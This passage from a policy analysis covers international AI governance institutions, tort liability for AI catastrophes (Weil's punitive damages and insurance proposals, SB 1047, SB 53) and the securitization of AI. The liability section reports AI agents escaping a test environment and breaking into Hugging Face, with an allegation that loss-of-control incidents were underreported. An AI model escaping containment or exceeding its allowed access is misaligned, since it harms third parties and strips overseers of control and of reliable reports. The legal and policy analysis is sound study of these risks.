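The second institution in the 2023 paper, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would write safety standards for the most capable models and help countries apply them. Governments would need a reason to adopt the standards. Ho and colleagues point to civil aviation, where countries can refuse flights from places that do not meet international standards. Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal by Trager and others that applies the same idea to AI. An international body would certify each country's regulation, and other countries would put up trade barriers against any country that failed certification or whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries.

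No existing body has anything like that power. The closest in membership is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN created in the same resolution as the panel. It meets for up to two days a year and cannot make rules. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended the first session in Geneva in July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The main proposal from the session was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing governance efforts instead of adding a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) predicts that this will help countries make their rules compatible, for example by agreeing on shared terms and ways of reporting incidents, but will not constrain the United States or China.

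The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments about "common understandings" on priorities, which is the closest the resolution comes to a negotiation. The General Assembly may then reconsider the terms of both the panel and the Dialogue at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI.

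Technical standards have moved further than political ones. In March 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, adopted a recommendation for benchmarking foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. A Chinese state-backed academy is leading work to turn it into a testing system. ITU recommendations are voluntary, but *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. Research cited by Maas and Villalobos found that American and Chinese engineers readily work together on technical standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones.

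Governments have also tried to agree on principles at a series of AI summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Each host sets its own agenda, and the series has no permanent staff or budget. In October 2024, *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) urged governments to move from symbolic gestures to enforceable commitments.

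The summits helped produce a network of national AI institutes, which began work in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union as founding members. China was not among them. The institutes compare their methods for testing models and run tests together. Each government pays for its own institute, and the network cannot require a company to do anything.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, is seeking a global AI deal through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, describes his pitch as Britain acting as an honest broker. Burnham said in September 2026 that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI. Britain will host the G20's leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027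 G20 Summit*, 2026).

On 30 November Burnham's office set out four subjects for a "Manchester Compact": human control, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and beneficial use. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the human control principle would require people to be able to intervene. Burnham also plans to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, so the compact has a powerful sponsor and officials to work on it. The four subjects mostly concern standard-setting. Independent checks could lead towards inspection, but the plan is not known to include an international inspectorate.

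The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a better place than most to look for an agreement that matters. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that in September 2026 its innovation ministers, including China's, issued a joint statement on emerging technologies, agreeing on policies that favour innovation and on training workers. Agreeing on limits for companies will be harder. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

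### Inspection

An inspectorate would check whether countries and companies kept their promises. Ho and colleagues describe several versions, some more intrusive than others. Countries might report on themselves, as they do on emissions under the Paris climate agreement. An outside body might check whether each country had good rules and enforced them. The most intrusive version would locate and inspect large data centres. Inspectors would need a right of entry, and each government would have to accept that rivals might learn its secrets.

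Training the most advanced models takes so much computing power that a large project would be hard to hide. Ho and colleagues therefore think that monitoring data centres might work, perhaps with automated checks that reveal little about the model itself. But they also cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in six years. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres could still catch whoever was training the most advanced model at the time, but they would soon miss anyone reproducing the leaders' earlier models.

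The IAEA grew too slowly to be an encouraging example for an AI agency. Governments founded it in 1957, it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, and it took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It gained stronger verification powers in 1997. A critic cited in Maas and Villalobos's review proposes instead copying the agency's missions that assess how ready a country is to regulate a nuclear programme. Such a mission would require much less of a government than a search of its data centres.

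The Elders, a group of former world leaders, urged countries in 2023 to ask the UN's International Law Commission to draft a treaty for an AI safety agency. No government is known to have put that request to the General Assembly. Researchers are still studying how verification might work, but no state has offered to host or pay for an inspectorate.

### Joint research

Ho and colleagues also proposed an AI Safety Project, a laboratory on the scale of CERN where leading researchers would work on making advanced systems reliable. It would need a great deal of money and computing power, as well as access to models owned by private companies, which would worry that visitors might copy them. Ho and colleagues also feared that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most dangerous systems.

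One much more ambitious proposal that Maas and Villalobos review would put all of the most advanced AI development in a single international facility and ban everyone else from training models above a certain size. It would combine a laboratory with an inspectorate to enforce the ban.

The national institutes' joint tests are the only official work that resembles the Safety Project, and they are very small by comparison. Countries have been more eager to share computing power. Chatham House mentions the EU's plans and a Brazilian programme that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. These are meant to make countries less dependent on American and Chinese technology, and improving safety methods is not their main purpose.

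### Sharing access

The last of the four institutions, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or build advanced AI and supply it to countries that the market serves badly. It was partly modeled on Gavi, a partnership that negotiates bulk vaccine purchases for poorer countries. The Collaborative would need money, agreements with developers, and a way to share useful systems without spreading dangerous ones. Ho and colleagues considered using access as a reward for countries that accepted safety rules, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with nuclear energy to states that give up nuclear weapons.

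No government yet sponsors sharing AI profits across borders, though several sponsor sharing the technology. Three academics writing on EJIL: Talk! found that access to the technology was the only recurring theme in countries' statements to the UN Dialogue that might lead to commitments.

China has gone furthest in setting up a new institution. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and a year later 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The members include Russia, Belarus and Serbia but not the United States. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of comments from CEIAS, a European research institute on Asia, notes that Chinese officials stress economic development and closing the gap between countries, with standards only one part of the agenda. One contributor calls China's bid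 for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now.

The ITU launched its own AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026. Its members are more than 40 heads of state, UN leaders and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, with no campaigners or academics. The commission cannot make rules. It copies a broadband commission set up in 2010, and after 15 years of advocacy by that commission, about a quarter of the world's people remain offline.

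None of these programmes is known to make access conditional on safety rules, so they deliver only the benefits half of Ho and colleagues' bargain.

| Function | Closest existing body | Staff and money | Furthest stage of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the science | UN scientific panel | 40 part-time experts; existing UN resources and donations | Fourth: the General Assembly adopted it |
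| Setting standards | ITU, with the Manchester Compact planned | ITU staff; British officials | Fourth for voluntary technical standards; second for the compact, which has no known full text |
| Inspection | None | Researchers only | Second: staff study methods, with no state sponsor |
| Joint safety research | Joint tests by national institutes | Each government pays for its own | Fourth for joint tests; first for a shared laboratory |
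| Sharing access | China's organisation and the ITU's commission | Budgets not known | Fourth: 29 countries signed China's agreement |

### Why some functions moved and others did not

Governments dislike giving outsiders authority over their affairs, and the existing bodies do not require it. The UN panel may not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue cannot bind anyone. Sovereignty is therefore a good explanation for the lack of inspectors. It explains the lack of a joint research laboratory less well, because a laboratory needs no authority over its members, and European governments built CERN without giving up control of their science.

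Rivalry between the United States and China is another obstacle. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* records American opposition at the Security Council the day before the Dialogue's launch in September 2025. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. But rivals can cooperate when they fear the same thing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the spread of nuclear weapons. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, and Fudan University (2026) reports that the meeting brought AI into a more practical dialogue between the two countries. A Chinese university has reasons to present the meeting favourably, but the fact that AI came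 up is some evidence that rivalry doesn't rule out any agreement.

Better verification methods would help an inspectorate, but their absence does not explain the lack of a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a system of inspections, and attempts to add one failed. A joint laboratory or an access programme could also start without inspectors. The lack of a treaty may itself hold back verification, since few people will pay to perfect inspection tools for a treaty that nobody is negotiating.

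Many of the proposals were vague. Ho and colleagues did not decide whether their four institutions should be new or grow out of old ones, and they gave no budgets. Vagueness about a host had held up the American licensing office, but vagueness helped the UN set up its panel. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague text for political convenience. The panel began work without settled rules for approving reports or handling conflicts of interest.

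The functions differ most in whose consent they require. Countries with no leading AI company could set up a panel, a forum or an access programme even if the United States objected. An inspectorate would achieve little without the United States and China, and a safety laboratory would need access to models owned by a handful of companies. Both functions that fell behind would have required those with the most advanced AI to give something up. The same explanation fits the Manchester Compact, which needs American and Chinese agreement and is at an earlier stage than the UN panel.

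### Should national rules have come first?

Maas and Villalobos describe a school of thought that favors regulating AI in the most important countries first and relying on the effects to spread. American export controls already affect who can buy advanced chips around the world. Companies that adapt their products to European law may find it easier to sell the same version everywhere.

National rules can also be made faster than international ones, and an international body may need them. Under the proposal by Trager and others, the global organisation would certify national regulators, so countries would have to create those regulators first. In July 2026 the ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, said that binding global rules were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. That would leave national rules and company policies to govern AI across borders.

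Ho and colleagues reply that national rules may fail even within the country that passes them. People can use AI products from abroad, and an engineered virus or a cyberattack that starts in a country with weak rules can harm one with strong rules. Governments also hesitate to restrict their own companies while rivals advance, so each may wait for the others to act first. Small countries also have reason to want an international forum because they have little influence over the American, European or Chinese rules that their citizens live under.

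Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek common safeguards through the G20 before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. This reverses the usual order and may give Britain more room to negotiate, but if the talks stall, the government would have a reason to postpone the domestic law too. Britain would probably have a stronger case in Manchester if it had already passed the rules it wanted others to adopt.

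The argument for national rules is strongest for standards and inspection, which depend on enforcement. It doesn't justify having delayed a scientific panel or waiting for a joint laboratory, since neither needs a national AI law.

### Ideal governance after 2018

Most later writers on international institutions looked for an organisation that had handled a similar danger and asked whether AI could have one too, rather than starting from the long-run questions that Dafoe's agenda had grouped under ideal governance. Maas and Villalobos deliberately concentrated on these proposals and gave less attention to the few that would invent a new type of institution.

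They left for future research whether one central body or many loosely connected ones should govern AI, whether a central body should decide by consensus or by majority, and how its mandate should change as the technology does. Ho and colleagues likewise found it unclear what procedures would make such a body both legitimate and effective. These questions of ideal governance have stayed at the first stage of uptake. Several groups have staff who work on international institutions, but none is known to employ a team to work out the best long-run arrangement.

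Diplomats already answer these questions without the research. One defence of this neglect is that a design for an ideal world is useless to a diplomat who needs agreement from 193 governments, and might soon be out of date, since AI could change which forms of government are possible. But governments still had to choose a rule for sharing seats on the UN panel. The UN resolution allows at most two members of any one nationality, so China and India, with more than a third of the world's people, can hold no more than four of the 40 seats between them. The United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, can hold two. Equal treatment of countries is a defensible rule, but so is giving more weight to population, or to the people most exposed to the risks.

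The Geneva Dialogue exposed a deeper disagreement over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI that respects international human rights law. The statement by the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Writers at EJIL: Talk! conclude that a common understanding will not come from human rights or basic principles of governance, and suggest building on access to AI instead. Countries could share much technology on that basis without agreeing on who should control it.

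## Why has liability for AI catastrophes made so little headway in legislatures?

Every country with a leading AI company already has courts that can make the company pay for harm, whereas governments would have to build an international inspectorate from nothing. A liability-first approach would use tort law, which lets people sue over injuries that no contract covers, to make developers careful, instead of relying on rules or licences set in advance. By December 2026, however, no American legislature was known to have made developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care.

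The fullest case for the approach is *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University. Weil had worked mainly on climate law (Filan 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*), and he treats AI risk as a similar problem, in which a company that does not pay for the danger it creates for strangers will create too much of it. He thinks AI should be easier to handle than greenhouse gases, because a court can often trace the harm to one system and its maker.

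### What negligence law leaves out

Under American negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which in practice means naming a sensible precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil expects this to be very hard with advanced AI, according to *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, his summary of his own article. Courts do not count a decision not to build the system as a precaution, so a company that takes every known precaution owes nothing if the remaining danger causes harm.

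Suppose a model still has a 2% chance of causing a $1 billion accident after its developer has taken every known precaution. The expected harm is $20 million. If releasing the model would earn the company $15 million, it will release it, because under negligence law it would not have to pay for the accident. Under strict liability, the company would lose $5 million on average by releasing the model, so it would have a reason to wait for a better safeguard.

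American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger. Using AI is no longer uncommon, but Weil would apply the doctrine to training and deploying systems that their makers cannot predict or control, which only a few companies do. Judges could do this themselves, or a state legislature could tell them to.

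Strict liability still fails for the largest harms. A company worth $500 billion loses everything if it must pay for $500 billion of damage, and it can lose no more if the damage is $50 trillion. If the disaster destroys the courts or kills everyone, the company pays nothing. One reader of Weil's summary suggested making programmers and operators share the liability. Weil replied that this would raise the largest harm anyone could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

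### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe without waiting for one to happen. He would do this through punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation and which courts normally reserve for malicious or reckless conduct. Courts would award them after a small accident that victims can sue over, if the same conduct also risked a catastrophe too large to insure.

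The punitive damages calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* depends on the expected uninsurable harm, which Weil calls N. A jury would estimate how much of this harm a reasonable person would have expected, given what the company knew or should have known.

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests an AI agent that has a 10% chance of escaping and doing $100 million of damage to other people's computers. The same weakness carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. To charge the company that $1 billion on average, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened.

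Now suppose a better testing environment would cost $200 million and halve both risks. It would prevent about $505 million of expected harm, so the company should buy it. The table shows what the company would save under three rules.

| Rule | Paid after an accident | Average cost to the company | Saved by buying the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $100 million | $10 million | $5 million |
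| Punitive damages of nine times compensation | $1 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| Weil's punitive damages | $10.1 billion | $1.01 billion | $505 million |

The safeguard is worth its price only under Weil's rule. The middle row reflects the US Supreme Court's 2003 statement that few punitive awards above nine times compensation would satisfy due process. In 2007 the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. But Weil wants punitive damages to reflect harm that has not happened to anyone. He admits that no precedent supports this and that judges are unlikely to adopt it on their own. Legislation could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the constitutional limits would still apply. A legislature might have more room if it made the payment a fine owed to the state.

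The award is also only as accurate as the estimate of N. If the true chance of catastrophe were one in a million, the right award would be $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and experts could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten. Weil answers that a jury needs only a figure within the range that reasonable people would have reached. Juries handle other uncertain losses this way, but they rarely have to choose between numbers that differ by a factor of a hundred.

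A badly designed award could also do harm. If a cheap patch could stop small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, heavy damages would encourage the company to use it, and those accidents would no longer warn of the larger danger. Weil would therefore scale the award by how closely the two risks move together. In the example, if measures that halve the small risk normally cut the catastrophic risk by only a quarter, the court would award about $5 billion.

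The remedy depends on small accidents happening fairly often. If the chance of one were 0.1% instead of 10%, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which would bankrupt almost any AI company. Weil concedes that his framework would not work well if decision-makers expected such "warning shots" to be rare. An incident in July 2026 helped his case somewhat, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and gained access to five customer datasets. A court could put a price on that loss, and better containment would reduce both that kind of loss and the danger of a worse escape.

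### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. The amount of coverage would depend on the capabilities the company expected before training, and then on those it measured before release. An executive who thought the risks were exaggerated would still have to persuade an insurer to sell the company a policy it could afford.

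A law would have to set the minimum cover, the deductible and the exclusions, all of which the 2025 catalogue of orphaned policies found unsettled. It would also have to set how much reinsurance, or insurance for insurers, to require.

An insurer whose payout is capped at $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion. A law that requires too little coverage therefore leaves the largest risks unpriced, while one that requires a lot may leave developers unable to buy a policy. Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, a passage quoted in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). If so, a strict insurance mandate could amount to a ban on the most advanced models.

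Exclusions could defeat the purpose of an insurance policy. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Reinsurance also matters because a flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. Weil's two remedies, punitive damages and required insurance, conflict in California, where public policy forbids insurers to cover punitive damages. Unless the legislature changed that rule, premiums would not reflect the punitive damages meant to account for catastrophic risk.

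The United States has solved a version of this problem for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large reactor's operator must buy $500 million of private insurance, and all operators share the cost of a bigger accident up to a total of about $16 billion. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing and Congress decides what to do. The industry guaranteed payment in exchange for a cap on its liability, so operators largely do not pay for the risk of the worst accidents. For AI, the government could insure catastrophic losses itself and charge developers according to their risk. That would not depend on warning shots, but officials would have to estimate the same tiny probabilities as juries would under Weil's proposal.

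### What legislatures did

Few of the bills that people describe as AI liability bills contained strict liability, and none of the best-known ones contained Weil's punitive damages.

| Measure | Effect on liability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Liability Directive | Would have made fault and causation easier to prove | The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 and announced its withdrawal in February 2025 |
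| California SB 1047 | Would have let the state sue developers who failed to take reasonable care against catastrophe | The legislature passed it in August 2024; the governor vetoed it that September |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the AI | A state senator introduced it in 2025; it did not become law |
| US RISE Act | Would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI that professionals use, if they publish technical documentation | A Republican senator introduced it in June 2025; Congress has not passed it |
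| US AI LEAD Act | Would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court | A Democratic and a Republican senator introduced it in September 2025; Congress has not passed it |
| California AB 316 | Stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own | The governor signed it in October 2025; it took effect in January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Would shield developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they publish safety reports | Its sponsor introduced it in 2026; it is not known to have become law |

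SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The bill covered disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It held developers to a standard of reasonable care, which made ordinary negligence law more specific, and gave the state's attorney general a clear right to enforce it.

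OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Anthropic asked for changes and got several. In August 2024 lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm had occurred, except where a threat was imminent. They also dropped a proposed state agency and the threat of perjury charges for false safety statements, and they replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the weaker duty of reasonable care. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings.

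A year later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, and the law gives victims of an AI disaster no new right to sue. New York narrowed its RAISE Act in a similar way. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to a version that dropped the ban, followed SB 53 closely and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

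The European directive would have let courts order developers of high-risk AI to hand over evidence. If a victim proved a relevant fault, judges could also have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output, unless the developer showed otherwise. The Commission withdrew the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the directive, blamed pressure from industry.

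Europe has nevertheless gone further than the United States. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but only for individuals, so a company could not use it to claim for servers damaged by an AI agent. Claimants still have to show that the product was defective.

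### Why the liability provisions kept falling out

SB 1047 and SB 53 are unusually easy to compare because they had the same sponsor, governor and subject. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, while SB 53, which replaced liability with disclosure, became law. This supports the view that legislators prefer disclosure, but the outcome may also reflect the work of an expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto, which recommended transparency in its June 2025 report. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, helped lead the group. Disclosure also costs companies little and lets lawmakers act without deciding how dangerous AI is.

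Industry opposition explains much of why liability has made so little headway. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and other large developers resisted it less than they had resisted SB 1047. OpenAI supported the Illinois liability shield, which Anthropic opposed. But the companies did not always object to paying for harm. Anthropic's proposed changes to SB 1047 would have replaced enforcement before an accident with stronger deterrence after one, which is close to the principle of a liability-first approach. Anthropic most opposed having officials judge its safety plans in advance.

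Companies also failed to stop some liability laws. In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, which lets people sue the makers of companion chatbots that break its safety rules. Parents whose teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots had campaigned on the issue. Their cause had the clear victims and perpetrators that attract Carpenter's gatekeepers. A catastrophe that has not happened has no victims or perpetrators, and it earns no fees for trial lawyers, who would otherwise be natural sponsors of stricter liability.

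Doubts about proving causation explain less of this lack of progress. The European directive addressed that problem and failed, while Newsom signed AB 316, which leaves the victim's burden of proving causation in place. Causation is also easier to prove for some harms than for others. Investigators can use computer logs to trace an AI agent's intrusion. If a terrorist used a chatbot's advice to make a virus, the developer could argue that the terrorist would have succeeded anyway, or that somebody else's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation.

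Some lawyers think courts can do their part under existing law, perhaps with modest additions. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the core problem, which is that developers create risks for other people. The gap-filling view would justify leaving tort law alone only if the regulation arrived. US regulation has mostly required disclosure, which does not make developers pay for the remaining risk.

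Stricter liability in America has also usually come from courts rather than legislatures. Judges made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, starting with the California Supreme Court in 1963, and most state legislatures that have since made major changes to tort law have limited what victims can recover. Given that history, the lack of a strict liability statute for AI is weak evidence against the idea. The lack of a statute is a bigger obstacle for Weil's proposal than for a simpler one, because the punitive damages he proposes probably require legislation.

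### The lawsuits of autumn 2026

State officials have not waited for new laws. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, filed separate suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits share lawyers and long passages of text. They accuse the company of harming children and deceiving adults through ChatGPT, so they concern everyday use of a product, not catastrophe.

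California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing and put them in an environment with known kinds of weakness. He says the company missed signs of escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

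OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on any of the claims.

Bonta relies on two old bodies of law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. He wants the court to order safer practices, take away any profits from the alleged violations and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants, OpenAI's company and its foundation. The maximum penalty would be $400,000 if a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, and $5 billion if the judge counted each of a million misled customers.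 California judges have counted violations generously before, ordering Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million in a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

A win for Bonta would establish that a company can break the law by carelessly testing a model it has not yet sold. A finding that the attack was foreseeable would not bind other courts, but it would help later victims describe the precautions a reasonable developer takes. Weil expected most negligence claims to fail at that step. The judge's order could also set detailed safety rules for one company. The nuisance claim is less certain. California courts used the doctrine to make paint companies pay for removing lead from homes, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to use it to hold Johnson & Johnson responsible for opioid addiction.

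Disclosure helps a case like this one, because much of Bonta's argument is that OpenAI's conduct did not match what it had told the public. Every safety framework that SB 53 requires a company to publish gives future plaintiffs more promises to compare with the company's conduct, so Wiener's second bill may have done more for liability than its text suggests.

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new advanced models. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The nonprofits base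 their case on the companies' own statements, such as the estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

Private plaintiffs may use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits have some chance of being allowed to sue. It will be harder to persuade one trial judge to halt an industry over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. Lawyers were already doubtful that September, when Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asked whether anyone could sue before a disaster.

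If the nonprofits won, they would establish that building a sufficiently dangerous system is itself wrong, however careful the builder, which negligence law cannot do. A partial victory is more likely. If the judge let the case proceed, the nonprofits could demand internal documents about how the companies assess catastrophic risk, which would be useful in other cases and to legislators. Neither the nonprofits nor Bonta is seeking strict liability, and neither suit would compensate Hugging Face.

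### How far liability had got by December 2026

Parts of the liability-first approach have reached different stages of uptake. Strict liability for advanced AI has reached the third stage in the United States, with bill texts in Rhode Island and Congress, but the fifty-state bills and test cases that the catalogue called for do not exist. In Europe, strict liability for defective software is about to reach the fifth stage, though it was designed for ordinary products. There is a published formula for punitive damages for uninsurable risk, but no known bill. Compulsory insurance has supporters but no agreed minimum, so it has not reached the third stage either.

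The approach has an energetic sponsor in Weil but little institutional support. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil that February, described him as a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, who regularly consults with legislators. This is more support than the Windfall Clause ever had, but no organisation is known to employ a team to draft liability bills and campaign for them state by state.

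Courts can also impose liability without legislation. If someone injured by an AI agent sued and a state's highest court agreed that training such systems was abnormally dangerous, developers in that state would immediately be strictly liable for both past and future accidents. Weil thinks the main advantage of legislation over court rulings is that it can set the rule before the first accident, since AI could advance too quickly for early cases to reach a verdict in time to change what companies do.

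## Did a proposal need a national security case to find a sponsor?

Courts make AI companies pay after an accident, and American legislatures have mostly declined to charge them for the risk in advance. Security officials can act before an accident. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models released three days earlier. It acted without waiting for an accident, trial or new statute. If governments act this early only on threats to national security, that would explain why some AI proposals found sponsors and others did not.

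### How an issue becomes a security issue

The theory of securitization comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who treated security as a status that people give to an issue. A *securitizing actor*, usually a leader or senior official, declares that something threatens the survival of a *referent object*, such as the nation. The actor argues that ordinary politics is too slow and asks for *extraordinary measures*, such as secrecy, emergency spending or limits on trade. The attempt succeeds only if an *audience*, such as legislators or voters, accepts it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of very capable AI, points out that security agencies have an advantage in winning that acceptance because they can classify information and so control what the audience knows.

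The theory does not address whether the threat is real. Leaders can securitize a trivial danger and ignore a grave one, so a proposal with a strong security case on paper may fail if no official makes that case.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) studied 25 American texts from government, scientific groups and the press, labelling passages by theme. It found two styles of argument in government. Threat-based arguments are for urgent, exceptional action against a named enemy. Risk-based arguments are for precautions, which ordinary regulators can manage, against conditions that could lead to harm. The 2019 report of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the President and Congress, mentions China 696 times. About 11% of the labels applied to that report concerned militarization and 3% concerned regulation. For President Biden's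 2023 executive order on AI, about 2% concerned militarization and 20% regulation.

Scientific and technical groups mostly made a third argument, that AI endangers humanity as a whole. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that such appeals have failed mainly because great powers put their own strength ahead of everyone's survival. Governments pursuing their own interests sometimes protect the world too. Several, for example, gave up their biological weapons for national reasons before they negotiated the convention that banned them.

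Governments also respond to a declared threat through the agencies and laws they already have. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words appear close together in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. In the European Union's texts, "safety" appeared near "health", and the most influential terms described the procedures for certifying products. In American texts it appeared near "robustness" and "reliability", and in Chinese ones near "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that each government responded to the same threat with the kind of regulation it already practised. Word patterns are weak evidence of what officials did, but the events of 2025 and 2026 fit the conclusion quite well.

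### The renamed safety institutes

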